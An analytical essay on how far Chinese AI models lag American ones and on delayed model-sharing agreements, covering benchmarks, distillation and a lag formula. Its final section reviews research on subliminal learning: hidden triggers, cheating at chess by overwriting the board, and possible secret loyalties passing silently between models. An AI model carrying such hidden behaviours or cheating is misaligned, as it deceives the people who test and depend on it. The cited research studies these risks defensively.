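CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, and assumes that

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On the scale CAISI reports, a 400-point advantage means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro solves half the tasks at a given difficulty, GPT-5.5 should solve 93 percent of them. CAISI then looks for when American models reached DeepSeek's level, and finds that V4 Pro performs about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

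The estimated gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. CAISI calculates that DeepSeek's published results would put V4 Pro only about two months behind. DeepSeek's technical paper estimates three to six months, according to CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank. CAISI committed to a set of tests before seeing the results, which makes its own estimate more credible than one based on results the developer chose to publish.

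The size of the gap also depends on how it is defined, because developers release models at irregular intervals. Suppose the frontier score is 50 in January and 60 in July, and a follower releases a model in December that scores 55. The follower is eleven months behind the last frontier model it beats and five months behind the first one that beats it. A straight line between the two frontier models reaches 55 in April, which puts the follower eight months behind. scaling01 prefers fitted lines for this reason in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*.

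The gap in ability between open and closed models can grow even if the gap in months stays the same. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen 14 points a year on its index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, the average gap of 8 points in 2026 would be nearly seven months, but the measured lag is four. Irregular release dates may explain part of the difference. The frontier may also have sped up, since 8 points in four months is 24 a year. That would fit METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has accelerated.

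Percentages are much less informative. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gives about 3 percent. On a rating scale, a percentage gap depends on where the scale starts. DeepSeek's score of 800 is 37 percent below GPT-5.5's 1,260. If CAISI added 1,000 points to every model's score, the gap would shrink to 20 percent with no change in the models' relative abilities.

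The latest Artificial Analysis ranking, in which Claude Fable 5.2 leads Kimi K3.1 Pro by 65 to 47, looks worse for China. Qi (祁) reports that the Kimi model is twelfth and that no Chinese model is in the top ten. The 18-point difference doesn't translate directly into months, and Raschka's comparison of release dates puts the same Kimi model only 93 days behind. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns of a possible gap of up to nine months, which is close to CAISI's April measurement.

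### Why benchmarks can understate the gap

Developers can tune a model to well-known tests or accidentally train it on text that contains the answers. The table compares CAISI's results on a public test of software engineering with those on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 | 41.7 |
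| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6 | 43.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6 | 80.1 |

GLM-5.2 is 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 points behind on the private one. Tuning may explain the difference, and Epoch AI suspects that distilled models are especially prone to it. But Claude Opus 4.8 also does much worse on PortBench, so some of the difference must come from what the test measures.

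Easy tests also make the gap look smaller. On CAISI's three mathematics tests, all five models scored between 95 and 100 percent, which leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher.

The same model can do well on one kind of test and much worse on another, as Kimi K3 did. When Moonshot announced it in July 2026, it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena, where people vote on models' answers. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the supposed American lead of six to twelve months might have collapsed. A week later, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published results on hacking tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. On a test of 41 software flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target program, whereas the best models did so 20 times on average. A person voting on short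 answers would never see such a difference, though these were preliminary results from a few tests in one field.

Measuring the gap by release dates introduces another error. In the online discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one participant argues that the gap is under two months, because Kimi K2.6 slightly outscored Claude Opus 4.6 two months after Opus came out. Another replies that Anthropic already had Mythos internally in February, which would make the true gap about six months. If a sharing agreement counts time from a model's first internal use, the baseline lag has to be measured from the same point.

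CAISI could also have overstated the gap, because it ran its agent tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro in a standard scaffold that comes with the testing software Inspect. Models often do best in the scaffold their developer built, so CAISI's estimate of the gap is too high if the standard scaffold lowered the Chinese models' scores more than the other models' scores.

### Whether distillation explains the narrowing

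Chinese models could have come this close without any distillation. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that ratio implies a lag of about six and a half months, close to Epoch AI's average. A tenfold ratio would imply a lag of twelve months, about five months longer than the average, and distillation, better engineering or something else would have to explain the difference. Outsiders know the actual ratio only roughly, so the size of the unexplained part is uncertain too.

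The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does so much worse on cyber tasks than in general rankings. A model that learned mainly from another model's answers might well have uneven abilities. But the unevenness could also arise because the developer had too few chips for reinforcement learning or cared more about other skills. GLM-5.2 has the opposite pattern, with cyber skills closer to the frontier than its overall ability, though Anthropic accuses its developer of distillation too.

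The most systematic evidence on catching up comes from Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*. They used Arena ratings from March 2024 to September 2026 to study 106 releases by 12 developers in eight categories, such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. For every 10 points a developer's model was further behind the best rival in a category, its next leading model improved by 4.8 points more in that category. Rating errors can create a false impression of catching up, because a model that scored too low by chance will probably be followed by one that scores higher. Raman and colleagues estimated that this effect accounts for only about 1 point, and their main figure already corrects for it.

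The gap between the leading model and lower-ranked ones has also narrowed. From July 2024 to September 2026, it shrank by 53 percent for the tenth-ranked model and by 66 percent for the fiftieth.

A developer can be far behind because its own model is weak or because its rival is strong. If followers were mainly learning from rivals' models, a stronger rival should predict a larger improvement. Raman and colleagues separated the effects of the developer's weakness and the rival's strength, and found no sign of this. A rival 10 points stronger was associated with a next model 0.8 points weaker, with an uncertainty range from about 3 points weaker to 1.5 points stronger. Developers seem to have improved most when their own models had the most room for improvement.

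This counts against the simple account that better teacher models help followers improve, but it doesn't rule out distillation. The calculation removes changes that affect all developers in the same quarter, so it would miss a benefit that every follower got from better American models. The 12 developers also include American leaders, who have less to learn from others. Because the study is observational, it cannot establish why developers improved.

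### A country seven months behind

A recipient seven months behind the leader in January 2028 already has a system as good as the leader's from June 2027. The model it receives dates from January 2027 and is five months behind the recipient's own system, so the recipient's effective lag stays at seven months.

Measuring from first use weakens this conclusion. Suppose the leader uses each model internally for three months before releasing it, while the recipient releases its models immediately. A seven-month gap between release dates is then a ten-month gap between first uses, and the shared model is only two months behind the recipient's own. If the release gap is nine months, the two models are equally good.

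For a country in this position, the agreement is mainly insurance against falling further behind. China's lag on Epoch AI's index has been as long as 14 months, or 17 months from first use under the same assumption. A handover when the lag was that long would have moved China forward five months. The insurance would be more useful if the leader stopped distillation and chip smuggling, because the recipient's own progress might then slow.

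### A country three years behind

The same handover moves a country that is 36 months behind forward by 24 months. Its hospitals, companies and armed forces get a far better model than they could have had otherwise. But the country may not be able to narrow the remaining twelve-month gap. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a three-year lag corresponds to a thousandfold difference. A country with so few chips can run only a small number of copies, and it probably has few people who have trained a large model.

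The country that started 36 months behind could still run a project like the one at Thomson Reuters, which used at most 368 chips, and adapt the model to its language or main industries. Its general system would stay about as far behind as the leader intended. The country would also depend on the leader. If the handovers stopped, it would be 36 months behind again two years later if it could not improve the model itself, or 30 months behind if its engineers could add three months of progress a year. The end of the agreement would barely affect the country that started seven months behind.

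Some recipients have more chips than they know how to use well. Epoch AI suspects that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size, and guesses that the same is true of the Chinese model Doubao Pro. A rich government that bought chips faster than it could hire researchers would be in a similar position. Suppose it is 18 months behind, the handover moves it forward six months, and it has the compute for extra training on the scale of Cursor's. If that training adds three months of progress, its effective lag falls to nine months. Such a recipient would gain more than most from the leader's training recipe, because its staff could not learn how to train the next model from the weights alone.

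## Estimating the margin that remains

Suppose a leader hands over each model L months after first using it. On the day of a handover, the recipient's system is L months behind the leader's. If the recipient's improvements make the shared model as good as one h months newer, the lag drops to L − h. Both sides then keep working. Because the unit is a month of the leader's progress, the leader advances t months in t months. A recipient whose research runs at r times the leader's speed advances r × t months, so the gap changes by t − rt:

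effective lag = L − h + (1 − r)t

Further training, scaffolding and better data mostly add to h, while help with research adds to r. The recipient's supply of chips limits both. Nobody has measured h or r for a recipient of a frontier model, so the values below are illustrative. They assume a twelve-month delay, a one-off gain of three months and a handover every six months. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the three-month gain corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.8.

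For a recipient that only runs the models it receives, h and r are both zero. It is 12 months behind on the day of a handover and 18 months behind just before the next one, for an average of 15. A 12-month delay therefore keeps the leader more than 12 months ahead on average, unless the recipient does some work of its own.

### Three recipients on the same schedule

| Recipient's speed (r) | Day of handover | Three months later | Just before the next handover | Just after it |
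|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 9 months | 10.2 | 11.4 | 9 |
| 1 | 9 months | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.2 | 9 months | 8.4 | 7.8 | 7.8 |

The slowest recipient works about as fast as the lab in the earlier Amdahl's law example, which had the shared model and the leader's staff and chips. It falls 0.4 months further behind every month and recovers that ground at each handover. Its lag averages 10.2 months, which is 4.8 months less than if it only ran the models. Of those 4.8 months, 3 come from the one-off gain and 1.8 from its own research.

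A recipient that matches the leader's speed benefits only from the first handover, because each later model, once improved, is only as good as the system the recipient already has. If the leader stopped sharing, the gap would stay at nine months, provided the recipient's speed doesn't depend on the shared models. If the recipient keeps up only because those models help with its research, r would start to fall as the last one aged.

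The fastest recipient is 7.8 months behind when the second model arrives. It keeps its own system, because improving the second model would leave it nine months behind. From then on, the handover schedule no longer determines the gap. The recipient has nine months to make up from the first handover and gains 0.2 months per month, so if nothing else changed, it would catch up 45 months after that handover.

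A one-off gain shortens the lag by a fixed amount, while a research speed above the leader's keeps shortening it. If the recipient remains slower than the leader, extra research speed makes little difference while the handovers continue. Raising r from 0.6 to 0.7 shortens the lag by at most 0.6 months, just before a handover, and the reset then removes the difference. An extra month of one-off gain shortens the lag by a month throughout. A leader should therefore worry less about whether a shared model speeds up the recipient's research than about whether it makes the recipient faster than the leader.

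A recipient could pass that point by having more chips or better researchers, but a developer with either advantage probably would not be the one receiving older models. The recipient is more likely to pass it because the leader slows down. If the leader halves its pace for safety and the recipient does not, an r of 0.6 becomes 1.2.

Even then, 45 months is probably too short. Part of a follower's speed comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes, as in Gan's model. Suppose the recipient's own discoveries give it a speed of 0.8, and copying adds 0.4 when it is nine months behind and proportionally less as the gap shrinks. At 4.5 months behind, copying adds only 0.2, so the total speed is 1, the same as the leader's. The gap would level off at 4.5 months instead of closing.

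The formula also holds h constant across handovers. If the recipient discovers a method the leader lacks, it can apply that method to each new shared model, and h will grow. If it only rediscovers a method the leader already knew, the next shared model will probably include that method.

### When the recipient is already close

A recipient uses the best system it has, so its lag after a handover is the smaller of its baseline lag and L − h. If the delay L is twelve months and the gain h is three, only recipients more than nine months behind benefit, so one that is seven months behind gains nothing. A recipient ten months behind moves forward by one month, even though the shared model is worse than its own until it has had the extra training.

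The leading Chinese developers may be in that last group, since most recent measurements put them four to eight months behind. A recipient seven months behind would gain only if the delay were shorter than ten months. With three months of internal use before each release, the same recipient would be ten months behind measured from first use, and a twelve-month delay would move it forward by one month.

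### What the formula leaves out

The formula applies the three-month gain immediately, but training takes time. If it takes three months, which is roughly what Epoch AI assumes for a new training run, the recipient has to keep using its previous system in the meantime. At an r of 0.6, its lag then ranges from 10.2 to 12.6 months instead of 9 to 11.4, so the recipient loses much of the gain from improving the model while it waits.

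A single lag figure also misses differences between skills. A recipient that starts twelve months behind might gain eight months in programming, where tests can check its work, but only one in general knowledge. It would then be four months behind in programming and eleven in general knowledge. Similarly, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 in people's votes but was far behind on hacking tasks. A leader mainly worried about cyberattacks should estimate h and r for cyber skills and ignore the average.

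The most important omission is that the leader may be speeding up. Suppose the leader's pace doubles, as METR thinks Anthropic's roughly has, and stays there for more than a year. An improvement that would have cut the lag by three months now cuts it by 1.5 months, so the lag on handover day is 10.5 months instead of 9. If the recipient hasn't sped up, its r falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and the lag grows to 14.7 months before the next handover. The gap in capability widens even more, because 10.5 months of progress at the new pace equals 21 months at the old one.

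The acceleration could go much further. Forethought, a research organisation, argues in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the first systems that can fully automate AI development might produce dramatically better ones within months, even without more chips. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and each new generation may take months to train. Forethought expects both constraints to slow progress but thinks there are plausible ways around them. CSET's report on a 2025 expert workshop notes that other observers see the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. If they are right, r will stay fairly stable and the simple formula will work reasonably well.

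The result is also sensitive to the inputs. With a gain of one month and an r of 0.4, the lag runs from 11 to 14.6 months. With a gain of six months and an r of 0.9, it runs from 6 to 6.6 months.

### How the terms of transfer change the result

A leader that finds a nine-month margin too small can change what it shares. The table gives rough guesses for a recipient that would otherwise have an h of 3 and an r of 0.6. The starting lag is how far the shared model is behind the leader when the recipient gets it.

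| Terms | Starting lag | h | r | Effective lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 12 | 3 | 0.6 | 9 to 11.4 |
| Access through an API | 12 | 1 | 0.6 | 11 to 13.4 |
| Access, but the recipient keeps its research to itself | 12 | 1 | 0.5 | 11 to 14 |
| Weights of a smaller version | 16 | 3 | 0.5 | 13 to 16 |
| Full weights that the recipient may not retrain | 12 | 1 | 0.6 | 11 to 13.4 |
| Full weights after 15 months | 15 | 3 | 0.55 | 12 to 14.7 |

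Giving the recipient **access instead of weights** mostly reduces h, because the recipient cannot train the model but can still build scaffolding around it and use it for research. If the recipient will not let the leader see its research, r falls too.

A recipient short of chips may still prefer API access. In Interconnects, Lambert points out that a developer can pay for an API as it uses it, while a large research cluster takes a very large financial commitment. A poor country that wants the model for its schools and clinics would lose little by not having the weights.

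It would be harder to stop a recipient from training on the model's answers. An official recipient is easier to watch than a company that hides its identity by using thousands of accounts, but a hospital that asks for 10,000 worked diagnoses looks much like a developer collecting training data. Toner warns that many of the measures AI companies might take against distillation would also flag legitimate work. Lambert thinks fully preventing distillation is almost impossible when customers can reach a model by many routes.

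In principle, the leader could refuse only requests for help with AI research. That would lower r without affecting the clinics, so it would harm the recipient less than most other restrictions. But much of AI research is ordinary programming, so a filter strict enough to slow that research would probably also hamper the recipient's software companies.

**Hidden reasoning** is another restriction, but it works only with an API. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of bypassing OpenAI's safeguards to obtain its models' reasoning, and Lambert thinks fear of distillation is also the likely reason Google's Gemini quickly went from showing its reasoning to hiding it. If the shared model is the recipient's best system, hiding the reasoning probably changes h very little, because a student trained on the full reasoning would still tend to be weaker than its teacher. It matters more when the recipient has a strong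 pretrained model that lacks a particular skill.

Hiding a model's reasoning hurts people who want to check its work, such as an engineer who needs to know why it rejected a design. It also hurts researchers. Lambert recalls that prominent early research on reasoning built on Gemini's visible reasoning.

**A smaller version** starts further back because it lacks some of the original's abilities. The table's figures are based on a loss equal to four months of progress. A small model would probably also be a poor assistant on long research projects, so r falls too. Although this is the most restrictive option in the table, it may hurt a recipient with few chips the least. If the smaller model needs a tenth as many chips, the recipient can serve ten times as many people with it.

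**Limits on retraining** are hard to enforce once the recipient has the weights. Providers' terms have long prohibited customers from using a model's outputs to build competing models, but Lambert wrote in February that no provider had taken action against any of the smaller developers. A government with its own data centre could retrain a model with much less risk of discovery. A recipient that obeyed the limit could not correct the model's faults or adapt it to local language, laws and industries, which are some of the most valuable peaceful uses of weights. The limit would therefore hurt an honest recipient far more than a dishonest one.

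**A longer delay** is easier to enforce because the leader only has to wait. If the recipient would gain three months, the leader would share its models after 15 months to guarantee a lag of at least twelve months on handover day. Time horizons have been growing fast enough that a model three months older can handle tasks only a little over half as long, so the table also lowers r slightly.

The longer delay makes the model worse for every purpose, including those that do not threaten the leader. A recipient 18 months behind would now move forward six months instead of nine, and one 12 months behind would gain nothing. The recipients nearest the frontier, who are the most able to start a race, are therefore the first to lose interest.

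If an agreement covers only models on public sale, the recipient may trail the leader's best system by much more than the scheduled delay. According to Lambert, frontier developers have internal-only models for generating synthetic data. Epoch AI says they could also reserve their most powerful models for themselves or for selected customers.

### Advances that spread and advances that do not

The recipient's speed also depends on what kind of progress the leader makes. *AI 2040* distinguishes algorithms that are easy to communicate, such as new model designs and better ways of adjusting the weights during training, from advances that do not spread easily. The second kind includes huge libraries of practice environments for reinforcement learning, software and chips designed for each other, and methods that work only with a great deal of compute. *AI 2040* proposes that the United States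 and China steer companies towards this second kind, which a secret project could not easily copy.

The distinction is also useful for delayed sharing. A model's weights contain the skills it learned in the leader's practice environments, but not the environments themselves. A recipient can use those skills, but it has to build its own environments to teach the next model. The more a leader's progress comes from such advances, the lower the recipient's r will be, even if the leader's researchers publish their ideas or discuss them informally.

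Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains why some methods favour whoever has the most compute. It draws on a 2025 paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design for language models. At about 10^15 training operations, switching from the LSTM to the Transformer was equivalent to having 6 times as much compute. At about 10^17, it was equivalent to having 28 times as much. The paper's extrapolation to the scale at which the Transformer first appeared in 2017 gives a gain of about 91 times.

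The same paper estimates that better algorithms made pretraining 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025, at the amount of compute developers were using by 2025. For a developer limited to 10^18 operations, pretraining became only 155 times as efficient. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months at the larger scale and every 13 months at the smaller one.

Sharing a method of this kind can widen the gap. Suppose the leader has ten times the recipient's compute, and a new method makes training three times as efficient at the recipient's scale and ten times as efficient at the leader's. Once both use it, the leader has about 33 times as much effective compute as the recipient.

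There are three reasons not to rely on this too heavily. First, Forethought has good evidence only for pretraining. It thinks reinforcement learning probably benefits similarly from scale but knows of no conclusive test. Second, some methods may favour the smaller developer. One paper Forethought cites found that filtering training data helps less as compute grows, and eventually not at all. Third, methods that depend on scale become easier to discover as compute grows, because even a bad implementation then beats the alternative. A recipient that bought enough chips might therefore discover these methods without the leader's help.

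A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* raises a related objection to the AI Futures Project's plan, asking what would stop a secret project from recreating algorithms that everyone else had agreed not to develop. A recipient could likewise use an older model to help rediscover what the leader withholds.

Advances that spread slowly by legitimate means can spread quickly through theft. Toner testified in April 2026 that hackers had recently taken four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies, and that much of it could probably help train advanced models. That January, a jury found Linwei Ding guilty of taking large amounts of confidential information from Google, much of it about the company's AI chips. Both cases involve training data or hardware, which *AI 2040* suggests would spread slowly.

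### Why a recipient might distrust the model

A recipient may also choose to use a shared model less fully than the terms allow, because the rival that supplied it could have planted harmful behaviour in it or passed on faults it had not noticed. A cautious recipient might use the model only to write training data, remove anything suspicious from the data, and train its own system on the rest.

Alex Cloud and colleagues found a problem with this precaution in 2025. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers, then fine-tuned another copy of the same model on the numbers. The second copy also came to prefer owls, although the data never mentioned them. The researchers called this subliminal learning. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that filtering the data for its meaning may therefore fail to control which traits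 a student model inherits.

Traits more worrying than a fondness for owls can spread in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student model trained on that model's number sequences answered in French on 23.5 percent of prompts with women's names and on none of those with men's names, so a tester who never tried a woman's name would have missed this behavior.

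In another experiment, the researchers altered a model so that it always tried to cheat at a computer chess game, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained only on numbers it generated tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model. When the numbers came from an unaltered model, the rate was at most 7.3 percent.

Dubiński and colleagues worry that secret loyalties might pass between models in the same way. A model with such a loyalty would behave well except when it could subtly help a particular person or government. They did not test this directly, and all their student models acquired weaker versions of their teachers' traits.

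The danger depends heavily on whether the teacher and the student started as the same model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave small teacher models a favourite animal and trained student models on numbers the teachers wrote. When both were copies of one model from the Pythia family, 97 percent of students favoured the animal more than every control student did, and the median increase was 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and saw their training data in a different order, the share fell to 19 percent and the median increase to 0.8 points, though one student gained 61. When one came from Pythia and the other from OLMo, a family with a different design, the figures were 14 percent and 2.5 points.

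Researchers disagree about whether the effect extends beyond copies of one model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace the effect to a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal calculations. The student learns the teacher's vector from the data. Different models represent the same concept with different numbers, which would explain why the trait does not carry over from one to another. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training (LoRA), which saves compute by training a small addition to the model instead of all its weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect is a product of this training method. But Tang and colleagues observed it when training all the weights of a model with 160 million parameters.

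Training the shared weights on text the shared model wrote is the riskiest option for a recipient, because the teacher and student are the same model, but it would also provide much of the recipient's one-off gain. Using the text to train an independently developed model is safer, but that model will probably be a little worse than the shared one. In the example, if the recipient's own model ended up a month behind the shared one, h would be −1 instead of 3 and the lag on handover day would be 13 months.

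Distrust can lower r too. A government that feared the model had hidden loyalties might keep the model away from its most important research code, where a subtle error could delay work by months. If that reduced its speed from 0.6 to 0.5, a recipient that still trained the shared weights would be 12 months behind before the next handover instead of 11.4. Having the weights lets the recipient test the model in isolation for as long as it likes, which it could not do through an API. But the French experiment suggests that it could still miss a behaviour whose trigger it never tried.
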